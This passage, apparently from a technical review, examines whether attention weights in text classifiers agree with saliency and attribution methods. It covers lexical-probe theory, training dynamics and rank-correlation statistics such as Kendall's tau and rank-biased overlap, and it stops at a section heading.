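One of the researchers recalls expecting the network to learn to copy the reorderings every time because the task looked simple, but the theory implied it would struggle. A prediction that contradicts the researchers' intuition supports the theory more strongly than a correlation found afterwards.

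The theory does not explain why some runs succeeded with flat counts, but it suggests that the difficulty lay in training rather than in what the network could represent. Snell and colleagues supported this with a further experiment. They sorted random starting values for the attention layer into good ones, from which training succeeded, and bad ones, then built networks with eight attention heads. Although a single head can express the solution, training usually failed when all eight heads had bad starting values. It usually succeeded when one of the eight had good ones.

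The last task in the table shows that word knowledge is not enough either. The counts are as informative as in the first task, but attention has to jump around the input in an arbitrary order, which a recurrent network learns much less readily than moving from left to right. Snell and colleagues present this as a failure of their assumption that attention weights can go wherever β is highest.

For classifiers, they ran the reverse of the uniform-attention experiment. They froze a randomly initialised network and trained only its attention layer, so the network could not learn word knowledge. This attention agreed with normal attention in 9% of IMDB reviews, while β^uf agreed with normal attention in 53%. In the same order, the figures were 19% and 65% on 20 Newsgroups, 15% and 52% on Amazon, 17% and 39% on AG News, 14% and 20% on SST, and 8% and 18% on Yelp.

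The comparison is uneven because equal attention still passes every word to the output layer, whereas a random output layer links words to labels arbitrarily and so gives attention nothing useful to learn from. But networks start training with near-equal attention and a random output layer, so the experiment is still relevant to which part can learn first.

### No direct comparison of attention and saliency

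Snell and colleagues conclude that their theory explains why attention correlates with saliency in classification. Their tables compare both scores with β^uf but never with each other, and two scores that agree with a third may still disagree.

For Kendall's tau there is an exact limit. If rankings a and c put a pair of words in opposite orders, then b must disagree with at least one of them about that pair. The share of pairs that a and c reverse is therefore no larger than the share that a and b reverse plus the share that b and c reverse. Without ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 − τ)/2, which gives

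τ(a, c) ≥ τ(a, b) + τ(b, c) − 1

The right-hand side is positive only if the two known values add up to more than 1. If both are 0.4, for example, the third is only guaranteed to be at least −0.2. In the six-word review, τ was 11/15 between attention and the probe and 9/15 between saliency and the probe. The value between attention and saliency therefore had to be at least 5/15, and it was actually 13/15.

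The top-5% measure guarantees even less agreement. On IMDB, attention's top word met the test against β^uf in 53% of reviews and saliency's in 62%, so both must have met it in at least 14% (calculated from the unrounded figures). Even in those reviews, the two top words could have been different words among the top nine.

The same columns can, however, prove that the methods disagree. If attention and saliency have the same top word in a text, both pass the test against β^uf or both fail it. On Yelp, saliency passed in 59% of reviews and attention in 18%. Assuming both columns use the same β^uf, the two methods must have had different top words in at least 41% of Yelp reviews. Snell and colleagues' main table omits Yelp, which appears only in their appendix.

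A common cause makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The theory is consistent with the modest positive correlations that Jain and Wallace measured, but it gives no reason to expect higher ones.

### Three objections to the probe

Most objections concern β. The first is that the theory assumes information about a word stays in that word's hidden state. In the task of finding the "1" among 40 symbols, this assumption no longer held after long training. By then, β^uf at the position of the "1" was no better than average.

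Something similar probably happens with real texts, since on every dataset the agreement between α and β^uf rose during training and then fell. Snell and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to its predictions, such as the failures on the copying task. That is a reasonable defence of a theory about early training, but it gives less support for reading β as a score for individual words in a finished network.

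Because of this rise and fall, the results depend on which training step is measured. Snell and colleagues reported β^uf from the step at which it agreed best with attention, and they chose that step using the same validation data as for the results. They reply that this inflates the figures very little and resembles the common practice of reporting validation scores. Chance alone could not have produced the results, because they evaluated each classifier at only 22 steps, and with 4,000 IMDB reviews the sampling error is below one percentage point. But the choice excludes later steps, where the information has drifted, so the table shows results only from the step most favourable to the theory.

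The remaining objection is that the best attention may put little or no weight on the position with the highest β, as in the example with three possible answers. Snell and colleagues used Multi30k to test how often this matters. Their translator had a linear output layer and performed about as well as their usual one. They chose this design because its loss is a convex function of the attention weights, so gradient descent can find the best weights for each output word. The top position under those weights met the 5% test against β for 53% of output words.

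They take this as strong agreement, and it is far above the 7% expected by chance. But for nearly half the output words, the ideal attention was highest somewhere else, which usually means any position other than the probe's first choice, because Multi30k sentences have a median of about 15 tokens. Disagreements like the one in the constructed example are therefore not rare, although many may be less extreme. Actual attention in the normal translator met the test for 49% of output words, nearly as often as the ideal weights did.

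### Polarity scores and attention scores

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, reached a similar account of classifiers by analysing the gradients in more detail. Their main model has no recurrent layer, so information cannot drift between positions. Each word w has an embedding e_w and two scores:

polarity score s_w = e_w · W

attention score a_w = e_w · V / λ

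W is the output layer, V is a learned vector, and λ is a fixed scaling factor that the researcher chooses. The polarity score is the lexical probe's log-odds for the positive class. A word's attention score is its input to the softmax, and in this model it is the same wherever the word occurs.

Sun and Lu prefer the attention score to the attention weight, which depends on the other words in the text. In the text "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the highest, even though it is a neutral word in the data.

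They sort words into positive, negative and neutral, according to the labels of the texts in which they appear. Near the end of training, the attention score of a word changes in proportion to

λ(V · W) π_w + ‖V‖² ρ_w + F_w

π_w is above zero for positive words, below zero for negative words and near zero for neutral ones. ρ_w is above zero for both positive and negative words, and near zero for neutral ones. It sums, over all the word's occurrences, how far the word's polarity score exceeds that of the whole text in the direction of the correct label. The same comparison with the average drives attention in Snell and colleagues' classifier. F_w adds similar effects from words with related embeddings.

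When the term with λ(V · W) is small, words that signal either class gain attention and neutral words do not, but a large term pushes the attention scores of positive and negative words in opposite directions. A very small λ, however, disturbs the learning of the polarity scores. The analysis also assumes that the classes are balanced and that every word is clearly positive, negative or neutral.

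In Sun and Lu's experiments on SST, IMDB and 20 Newsgroups with λ = 10, both kinds of signal word generally had higher attention scores than neutral words, as expected. Sun and Lu examined only words that had a strong association with one label or almost no association with any, so the comparison left out the many words in between.

At λ = 100 on SST, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral ones, yet accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 82.2% at λ = 10. The large λ made the attention weights almost equal, and the polarity scores alone were good enough to classify the texts. Adding a penalty on V · W restored higher attention scores for signal words but did not noticeably improve accuracy. A setting that hardly affects accuracy can therefore change whether predictive words get more attention than others.

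### The order of learning in transformers

Snell and colleagues used recurrent networks in their experiments. Later work on transformers supports the order of learning they described, with some qualifications. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) studies a small transformer that must decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, which is almost the same task as finding the "1". In ordinary training, the output layer singled out the symbol before attention did.

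They also prove that the order of training matters. One step on the output layer, one on attention, and then further training of the output layer are enough to learn the task. Skipping the first step fails if attention starts out equal. Training only one of the two layers also fails.

*How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the weights of multi-layer transformers early in training, when they learn to predict the next word of natural text. The leading term of the output layer is the frequency of each word pair minus the average for the first word. This has the same form as Snell and colleagues' result, with adjacent words in place of input and output words. The leading term grows in proportion to the learning rate times the number of steps, while the weights that determine attention grow with roughly the fourth power of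 that product. When the product is 0.1, its fourth power is 0.0001, so attention barely changes at first.

However, attention does not always move to the most predictive words next. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) find in *Focus and Dilution* that attention in a one-layer transformer first concentrates on frequent tokens. This focus weakens as the embeddings adapt, and the cycle repeats as the network learns to distinguish rarer tokens. In sentiment classification, a common neutral word gains no attention because it appears about equally often in positive and negative texts, so its effects cancel. Next-word prediction lacks this cancellation, so frequent words can gain attention.

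The two stages may also overlap. *How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (2023) credits Snell and colleagues with the first explicit two-stage assumption for attention heads. It reports that the stages depend on the initial weights and learning rate and usually aren't visible with common default settings, but that a two-stage approximation captures the main features of normal training.

### Information that is available and information that is used

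Even if attention and β agree on the top word, β shows what the output layer could do with a hidden state, not what the network did with it. In the two-class network, for example, a word with a very high β and almost no attention hardly affects the prediction.

Separately trained probes can also memorise their training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising each word's label. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

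"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" probed the hidden states of ELMo, a recurrent language model, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. It also trained each probe on a control task, in which every word is assigned a random label, and defined selectivity as the real-task accuracy minus the control accuracy. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe does as well on the real task, but it can memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy.

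Other researchers doubt that control tasks measure the right thing. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task gives each word one fixed label, so it rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language, where a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on a control task and so appeared to be the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite.

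Memorisation is not a concern for the lexical probe, but in translation the output layer may respond unreliably to a single hidden state. That layer is not linear, and in the uniform-attention network it has only received averages over whole sentences.

β^uf is also further removed from any particular prediction than β is, since it comes from a different network. When attention agrees with it, the word with the most attention is one that a network can learn to associate with the output from the same training data. Establishing that the normal network relied on that word in a given text would require changing the word, or its hidden state, and observing what happens to the prediction.

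## The case against judging explanations by their agreement

Jain and Wallace argued against attention as an explanation because its weights ranked words differently from gradients and leave-one-out. This argument assumes that the other methods are a suitable standard, but Neely and colleagues doubt that any method is. They compared several attribution methods in a workshop paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), and found that in most cases none of them agreed. In a fuller study a year later, they asked researchers to stop using rank correlation to evaluate attention.

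### Models, texts and attention rollout

The 2022 study used a BiLSTM with a single attention layer, like Jain and Wallace's, and DistilBERT, a pretrained transformer with about 67 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

Two of the five datasets contain single texts, which are sentences in SST and reviews of up to 240 tokens in IMDB. The other three contain pairs. The task in SNLI and MNLI is to decide whether one sentence implies another, and in Quora it is to decide whether two questions are duplicates. For each dataset, Neely and colleagues trained three copies of each model from different random seeds, scored 500 test texts with each copy, and averaged Kendall's tau for every pair of methods.

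For the BiLSTM they used the raw attention weights. DistilBERT has several heads in each layer, so they combined the weights by attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced. For each layer, rollout averages the heads into a matrix A, whose row i holds the weights that position i gives to every position. A transformer layer also adds its input to its output, so each position keeps part of its earlier state. Rollout represents this by mixing in the identity matrix I, then multiplies the layers together:

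Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

rollout = Â_last × … × Â_2 × Â_1

The words' scores come from the row of the result for a special token. The model adds this token to the start of each text, and the classifier bases its prediction on the token's final state.

Suppose a model has two layers. In the second layer, this special token takes 0.6 from itself, 0.4 from "dull" and nothing from "waste". In the first layer, the special token takes 0.1 from "waste", and "dull" takes 0.3 from "waste". Rollout then gives "waste" a score of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.18, although the second layer alone would give it zero.

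Rollout ignores the rest of the network, including the layers that transform each state between attention steps. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" to mean only the propagation that the rollout formula encodes, not the exact changes in the hidden states.

### The five attribution methods

LIME fits a linear model to the classifier's predictions for masked versions of a text, then uses each word's coefficient as its score. Masked versions closer to the original count for more in the fit. Neely and colleagues used 1,000 masked versions of each text.

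Integrated Gradients addresses saturation. It starts from a baseline input b, moves towards the real input x in m equal steps, and averages the gradient along the way:

IG_l = (x_l − b_l) · (1/m) Σ_k ∇_l f(b + (k/m)(x − b))

The baseline was the padding token, a filler that makes texts equally long. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate the benefit of Integrated Gradients over a plain gradient with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so a plain gradient makes the input look almost irrelevant. Integrated Gradients attributes the full 0.993 to the input.

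DeepLIFT also uses a baseline. It compares each unit's activation with its activation on the baseline input, and passes the differences back to the input words. A word can therefore get a score even when its gradient is zero.

SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that word is added, if the words of a text are added one at a time in every possible order. An exact calculation needs a prediction for every subset of the words, or over a million for a text of 20 words. Neely and colleagues approximated the values with Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT.

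### Low agreement among established methods

The table gives average τ values calculated from Neely and colleagues' results. The columns for "other methods" leave out the two pairs in which one method builds on the other.

| Dataset | BiLSTM: attention with the five methods | BiLSTM: other methods with each other | DistilBERT: rollout with the five methods | DistilBERT: other methods with each other |
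|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | .22 | .66 | .19 | .11 |
| SST | .13 | .66 | .10 | .10 |
| MNLI | .24 | .36 | .22 | .18 |
| Quora | .05 | .23 | .14 | .06 |
| SNLI | .27 | .22 | .17 | .10 |

Attention's agreement with each of the other methods ranged from 0.01 to 0.32 in the BiLSTM, and rollout's ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 in DistilBERT. On every dataset, rollout agreed with the other methods at least as much as they agreed with each other, so rejecting rollout for low agreement would mean rejecting LIME and the other methods too.

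The most surprising disagreement is between the two versions of SHAP. In DistilBERT their τ with each other was only 0.04 to 0.18, although both are meant to approximate the same Shapley values. If there are no ties, any three rankings satisfy τ(a, c) ≥ τ(a, b) + τ(b, c) − 1, so the two versions' τ values with the exact Shapley ranking can add up to at most 1.18. On every dataset, at least one version must therefore have a τ of 0.59 or less with the ranking it is meant to estimate. This disagreement is evidence about the approximations, not about attention.

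Rollout's τ values are low even where DistilBERT depends on attention. On MNLI, replacing the model's attention weights with equal ones cut accuracy from 77.9% to 59.9%, and rollout's average τ was 0.22. In the BiLSTM, equal weights changed accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

Agreement is not always low in transformers. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the missing verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares each word's position in two rankings and, like τ, runs from −1 to 1. For the last layer, rollout's correlation was 0.54 with gradients and 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word. In DistilBERT on SST, its correlation with gradients was 0.13. A verb's number depends mainly on its subject, so methods may agree better when one word determines the answer.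 The two models also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task.

### Why Neely and colleagues reject the test

Neely and colleagues' main argument, based on these figures, is that there is little reason to require attention to agree with established methods if those methods don't agree with one another.

Neely and colleagues add that explanations can look alike while Kendall's tau (τ) is close to zero. In one SST sentence, nearly every method highlighted the word "technically", but τ averaged only 0.01 across the methods because it also counts the order of all the other words. This is an objection to τ more than to comparing explanations, since a measure of the top few words could have detected the match. But they share Jain and Wallace's doubt about how many words to count, and note that other researchers have also found widespread disagreement among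 the top features.

They also doubt that a single correct ranking exists. Their example is the MNLI pair "But there are many more who still need our help" and "10,000 people still need our help". The methods highlighted different words, and it is hard to say which method was right. When two words together create a contradiction between sentences, there is no obvious reason to rank one above the other.

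*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) supports this doubt with a formal argument that no ranking of features carrying overlapping information can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. An accompanying experiment compared ten copies of DistilBERT with small random changes to their weights, and the average Spearman correlation between their word rankings was 0.637. Because the copies are different networks, this result shows that rankings are sensitive to small changes in weights, but it doesn't show that one network has several correct rankings. The paper acknowledges that an impossibility proof for transformer attention would need different axioms.

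Jain and Wallace's test only measures whether attention tracks the effects of changing words, though, so it does not depend on a single correct ranking. Even if several rankings are legitimate, attention could still predict those effects poorly.

Neely and colleagues advise trying various methods and having people judge whether the explanations match human intuition for the task, possibly alongside other diagnostic tests. The human judgements would measure plausibility, so they cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

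### Single reviews, where the other methods agree

Established methods agree with each other for the BiLSTM on single texts, the case that started the dispute, despite the claim that they don't. On IMDB, τ between the five methods was 0.56 to 0.94, while τ between attention and any of them was at most 0.25. The highest values come from pairs of methods that build on each other, but without those pairs the range is still 0.56 to 0.74, and it includes LIME, which uses no gradients. A low τ for attention is therefore informative here, because the other methods agreed on the same texts and model.

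The way the scores were ranked could exaggerate the gap, because the five methods give signed scores and attention weights are never negative. Neely and colleagues do not say whether they ranked the scores by signed value or by absolute size. Sarpong and Commey include this choice in a checklist of what attribution studies should report.

The choice could matter a great deal. Take a pair of words and look at the one whose score is larger in absolute size. In a signed ranking it comes first if its score is positive and second if its score is negative. If a share p of the words have positive scores, regardless of size, then the expected agreement between the two rankings is

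τ(size, signed value) = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

If attention matched the absolute sizes of the scores perfectly and 61% of the words had positive scores, its τ with the signed ranking would be about 0.22, which is the average on IMDB. The other methods' agreement with one another would not fall in the same way, because they mostly assign the same signs.

Signs are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Jain and Wallace used unsigned scores, and attention still agreed less with gradients and leave-one-out than those two did with each other. The difference between 0.22 and 0.66 may be exaggerated, but its direction matches the earlier work.

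### Methods that compute different quantities

Two methods can rank words differently even when both work as intended, because they measure different things. Suppose a classifier's score for "negative" is 0.9 if a review contains "dull", "waste" or both, and rises by 0.1 if the review contains "slow". For a review with all three words, leave-one-out gives "slow" 0.1 and the other two zero, because removing either "dull" or "waste" leaves the other in place. Shapley values split the 0.9 equally, giving "dull" and "waste" 0.45 each, and give "slow" 0.1. Leave-one-out therefore ranks "slow" first, while Shapley values rank it last.

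Attention differs even more from the other methods, because it reflects one point in the computation while saliency methods typically cover all of it. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers evaluate attention by comparing it with gradients, since anyone who trusts gradients as the standard could use them directly. They consider convenience a weak excuse for using attention instead, because computing a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. They accept that attention can be useful for other purposes, such as studying what the attention layers do.

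They advise preferring saliency methods but do not say which one to choose. For the BiLSTM on single texts, the choice makes little difference, since Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had a τ of 0.73 on IMDB and 0.87 on SST. For DistilBERT, their τ was only 0.05 to 0.22, so a developer could get very different lists of important words depending on the method.

Rollout also does not depend on the class being explained. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) ranked the words of each text once for the predicted class and once for another class, then computed τ between the two rankings. In transformer text classifiers, rollout's average τ was close to 1, so its explanation barely changed with the class. Several methods designed to explain a particular class scored below 0.05. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same property of rollout in image classifiers.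 A ranking that stays the same for every class cannot closely match rankings that change with the class.

Sarpong and Commey turn such differences into a general condition. They hold that disagreement is informative about a model only to the extent that two methods share four choices:

- the value function, which defines what the model outputs when some words are absent
- the baseline
- the path from the baseline to the real text
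- the distribution of altered texts

They recommend that, before reporting a real disagreement, researchers check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as words or tokens. Researchers should then compare the value functions and baselines, and measure each method's approximation error by running it with a larger budget.

Neely and colleagues' comparison does not meet this standard. LIME and Integrated Gradients alter the text in different ways, and attention has no baseline. The study does not report how much LIME's explanations vary when it is rerun with a new sample of 1,000 masked texts, so some of the disagreement in DistilBERT could be sampling noise.

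But the condition is too strict if applied literally. Two methods that shared all four choices would hardly differ, so most of the remaining disagreement would be approximation error. Comparing methods that compute different quantities can also be informative about a model when their definitions are clear. In the example with "dull", "waste" and "slow", leave-one-out and the Shapley value disagree because two of the words can stand in for each other. The two methods would have given identical scores if every word had contributed independently, so their disagreement shows that the words interact, which neither set of scores would show alone.

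### Identical scores for different behaviour

Agreement can also be uninformative. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods with two properties:

- Complete: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output for the baseline.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

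Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. In the simplest case, with one input feature and a baseline of zero, completeness requires the feature's score to be f(x) − f(0). If f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1, every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 at x = 1, whether the output is rising, falling or flat at that point. The methods agree perfectly, but their shared score does not show how a small change to the input would affect the output.

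Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for any sufficiently flexible class of models, including neural networks of reasonable size. For any way a model might behave near an input as one feature changes, and any number as that feature's score, the class contains a model that behaves that way and for which every complete and linear method gives the feature exactly that score.

Therefore, nobody can be guaranteed to do better than chance when using such scores to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart. If a rule uses the scores to decide whether a model is sensitive to a feature, and it detects at least 80% of sensitive models of a given kind, then there are insensitive models that it will also call sensitive at least 80% of the time. The plain gradient does not have this problem for sufficiently small changes to the input.

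The theorems in this work limit what complete and linear scores can reveal about a model's local behaviour. In the models constructed for the proof, methods that produce such scores agree exactly, which counts against treating agreement as a sign of faithfulness. The theorems do not show that disagreement between methods is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey cite them as proof that it is.

The theorems describe what can happen in some model, not what usually happens in trained text classifiers. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on tabular data and images, but not on text. In these experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the model was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables, but no method did much better than chance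 on images.

For the BiLSTM on IMDB, the high agreement between LIME and Integrated Gradients is some evidence against the worst case. LIME's scores come from the model's predictions for masked reviews, so a τ of 0.65 suggests that Integrated Gradients largely reflects how the model responds to masking. This agreement doesn't show how the model would respond to other changes, such as replacing "dull" with "slow". Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters, then running the model many times to measure its effect. When that is practical, researchers don't need to rely on agreement between methods.

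### Agreement in studies of large language models

Sarpong and Commey call attribution for large language models largely an open problem. The same prompt can produce different replies, gradients take a lot of computation in very large networks, and it is unclear whether to score tokens, phrases or whole documents. Recent studies of language models still calculate rank agreement, but for purposes other than testing attention.

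*XU-RS* (2026) uses agreement to check that one method gives stable results on a Llama model. When the calculation is repeated with different random seeds or reference texts, the rankings of a question's sections must have a median Spearman correlation of at least 0.90, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens must overlap by at least 75% on average. The paper states that these criteria do not test whether the scores identify meaningful evidence. This stability check is close to the check on approximation error that the DistilBERT comparison lacks.

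*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares methods that score training documents rather than input words. It uses Kendall's tau, Spearman's correlation and a statistic that gives more weight to the top of each ranking. It also trains a simple classifier that takes one method's scores for two documents and predicts which document another method ranks higher. The researchers added this test because two methods can produce different overall rankings and still agree about the relative importance of individual documents.

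## Whole rankings or top words: how the choice of statistic changes the answer

Researchers can reach different conclusions from the same scores if they use different statistics to measure agreement. In the invented review "the film was a dull waste", attention and the lexical probe put 13 of the 15 word pairs in the same order, so τ is 11/15 (0.73). But attention ranks "waste" first and the probe ranks "dull" first, so 𝒜, which compares only the top words, is 0.

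Conversely, τ can be low when 𝒜 is high. Suppose two methods both rank "waste" first but put the other five words in opposite orders. They agree on the five pairs that include "waste" and disagree on the other ten, so τ is −5/15 (−0.33), yet 𝒜 is 1. Something like 𝒜 is what a reader needs to know only which word a heat map will make darkest. Anyone planning to delete the least important half of a text needs to know about the whole order, which τ describes better.

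### How unimportant words lower tau

Jain and Wallace conceded that irrelevant words add noise to τ. A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose two methods rank the same k words at the top of an L-word text, in the same order, and rank the remaining words at random. Every pair that includes a top word is then in the same order. The other pairs cancel out on average, which gives

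expected τ = 1 − C(L − k, 2) / C(L, 2)

where C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 is the number of pairs among n words. With k = 4, the expected τ is 0.37 for a text of 20 words, 0.19 for 40 words and 0.04 for 180 words. With k = 1, the formula simplifies to 2/L.

The next table applies the formula to Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM results for attention and gradients. The last column shows how many top words the methods would have to agree on perfectly to produce the measured τ if they ranked the rest at random.

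| Dataset | Average length | Measured τ | Expected τ, top 4 agree | Top words needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 14 | .36–.42 | .51 | 3 |
| SST | 19 | .38–.40 | .39 | 4 |
| AG News | 36 | .35–.42 | .21 | 7–8 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 115 | .08–.13 | .07 | 5–8 |
| IMDB | 179 | .37 | .04 | 37 |
| CNN | 761 | .20 | .01 | 80 |
| Discharge summaries, diabetes | 1,858 | .38–.47 | .004 | about 400–500 |

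On SST, a τ of about 0.39 is compatible with perfect agreement on the four most important words. The very low τ for 20 Newsgroups, which looks like the worst failure in the study, is also compatible with agreement on the top five to eight words. The calculation doesn't show that the methods did agree on those words, since weaker agreement spread over the whole text could produce the same τ.

On IMDB, the measured τ is much too high to come from agreement on a few words, so attention and gradients must agree to some extent about many words in the middle and lower parts of the ranking. The same is true of LIME and gradient-based methods. Neely and colleagues found a τ of up to 0.65 between them on IMDB, which would require perfect agreement on about 73 of 179 words if the rest were ranked at random. So when attention shows lower agreement than those methods on long reviews, much of the gap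 comes from words that no heat map would highlight.

Noise in the order of the low-ranked words is a poor explanation for very low values of τ on short texts. In Neely and colleagues' BiLSTM, attention had a τ of only 0.11 to 0.14 with the other methods on SST. If two methods agreed perfectly on the top word of a 19-word sentence and ordered the rest at random, τ would average 0.11. It would average 0.20 if they agreed on the top two words and 0.30 if they agreed on the top three. The methods therefore can't have agreed reliably on the top two or three words unless they ranked the remaining words in partly opposite orders. Signed scores could cause this by putting strongly negative words at the bottom.

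### The same scores measured both ways

Snell and colleagues report 𝒜 in their main results and τ in an appendix, so their data show how much the choice of statistic matters. The table compares attention (α) and gradient saliency (Δ) with β^uf, the lexical probe from a network trained with equal attention. The 𝒜 values are percentages.

| Dataset | Median length | τ(α, β^uf) | 𝒜(α, β^uf) | τ(Δ, β^uf) | 𝒜(Δ, β^uf) |
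|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 17 | .117 | 20 | .150 | 22 |
| AG News | 40 | .263 | 39 | .206 | 43 |
| Amazon | 72 | .152 | 52 | .093 | 50 |
| Yelp | 74 | .204 | 18 | .210 | 59 |
| IMDB | 178 | .128 | 53 | .126 | 62 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 207 | .161 | 65 | .065 | 65 |

For attention, τ is nearly the same on IMDB and SST, but 𝒜 is 53 on IMDB and 20 on SST. In a 178-word review, the top word belongs to only 177 of 15,753 pairs, so matching it adds only about 0.01 to τ. On SST, matching the top word in every sentence would be enough to produce the measured τ of about 0.12. Because the top words matched in only a fifth of the sentences, most of the agreement there must come from the order of the other words.

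The IMDB and SST texts also differ greatly in length, and 𝒜 is stricter on short texts. Yelp gives a cleaner comparison because both scores apply to the same reviews. There, attention and saliency agree with the probe β^uf almost equally by τ (0.204 and 0.210), but saliency agrees with it far more by 𝒜 (59, against 18 for attention).

The two statistics also rank the datasets differently. For attention, they put 7 of the 15 pairs of datasets in the same order and 8 in opposite orders. For saliency, they put 5 pairs in the same order and 10 in opposite orders. 20 Newsgroups has the lowest τ for saliency but the highest 𝒜, so it is the dataset where saliency matches the probe worst by one statistic and best by the other. The columns may describe slightly different networks if Snell and colleagues chose the training step for β^uf separately for each statistic.

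In translation, τ between attention and β^uf was only 0.05 to 0.09, although 𝒜 was 29 to 36. For English–Dutch news, where the median source sentence has 30 tokens, perfect agreement on the top word and random order elsewhere would give a τ of 0.07, compared with the measured 0.045. A τ close to zero is therefore weak evidence of disagreement when often only one source word matters for each output word.

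### Other ways to compare two lists of scores

Spearman's correlation (ρ) depends on d_l, the difference between the positions of word l in the two rankings. Without ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_l d_l² / (L(L² − 1))

Spearman's correlation squares the differences in rank, so one large move lowers it more than several small moves adding up to the same distance. This only slightly reduces the effect of noise in the order of the lower-ranked words. If two methods agree on the top four words and rank the rest at random, the expected correlation is 0.49 for 20 words, 0.27 for 40 and 0.07 for 180.

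Pearson's correlation (r) uses the scores themselves. For scores u and v with averages ū and v̄,

r = Σ_l (u_l − ū)(v_l − v̄) / √(Σ_l (u_l − ū)² · Σ_l (v_l − v̄)²)

Pearson correlation equals 1 when the two sets of scores, plotted against each other, fall on a rising straight line. Words with scores far from the average affect it most, so the many words with scores near zero have little effect.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how differently two methods divide a total of one among the words. With m_l as the average of u_l and v_l,

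JSD = ½ Σ_l u_l log(u_l / m_l) + ½ Σ_l v_l log(v_l / m_l)

Jensen-Shannon divergence ranges from 0 for identical scores to a maximum of 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), whatever the length of the text. It requires positive scores that add up to one, which suits attention but not signed gradients or the probe. Dividing each β by the sum of all of them would give "a" in the example 13% of the importance, even though its β of 0.5 is neutral.

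Weighted τ gives some pairs more influence than others:

weighted τ = Σ w_ij c_ij / Σ w_ij

The sum runs over all pairs of words i and j. The term c_ij is 1 if both methods order the two words the same way and −1 if they don't. The pair's weight, w_ij, can be computed by adding or multiplying the two words' attention weights.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO) goes down both lists together. At each depth d it computes O_d, the share of words that the two top-d lists have in common, and then averages these shares with decreasing weight:

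RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) O_d

The researcher chooses p between 0 and 1. The top word gets half the total weight when p = 0.5 and a tenth when p = 0.9.

The table applies these statistics to the six-word review. RBO counts the overlap as complete beyond the sixth word.

| Statistic | Question it answers | α and Δ | α and β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's τ | How often do the methods order two words the same way? | .87 | .73 |
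| Spearman's ρ | How far do words move between the rankings? | .94 | .89 |
| Pearson's r | Do the same words get unusually high scores? | .96 | .92 |
| JSD (0 is best) | How differently do the methods divide up the importance? | .02 | .06 |
| Weighted τ, weights added | As for τ, with more weight on attended words | .96 | .66 |
| Weighted τ, weights multiplied | As for τ, mainly among attended words | .99 | .13 |
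| RBO, p = 0.5 | How similar are the lists near the top? | .98 | .49 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | How similar are the lists at greater depth? | .98 | .89 |
| 𝒜 | Is one method's top word near the top of the other's list? | 1 | 0 |

Attention and saliency agree closely on all of these statistics. For attention and the probe, the results range from 0 to 0.92 because the two methods rank the two most important words in opposite order. This swap has little effect on Pearson's correlation, since both words score high in both lists. Multiplying the weights makes the swap the main influence on the result, because the pair "dull" and "waste" then holds 43% of the total weight.

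Weighted τ and RBO reduce the noise from low-ranked words, but each requires a choice that can change the result. Weighting each pair of words by the product of their attention weights also hides the most serious kind of disagreement. If attention gives almost no weight to the word that gradients rank first, every pair containing that word counts for almost nothing.

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) compares attention with mutual information, a measure of how much information the hidden states carry about the model's output. It uses weighted τ with attention scores as the weights, so mismatches near the top count more. When attention scores were nearly equal, their order did not match the order by mutual information. This is a reason to give near-ties less weight, whereas ordinary τ weights all pairs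 equally.

### Why Pearson correlations look higher

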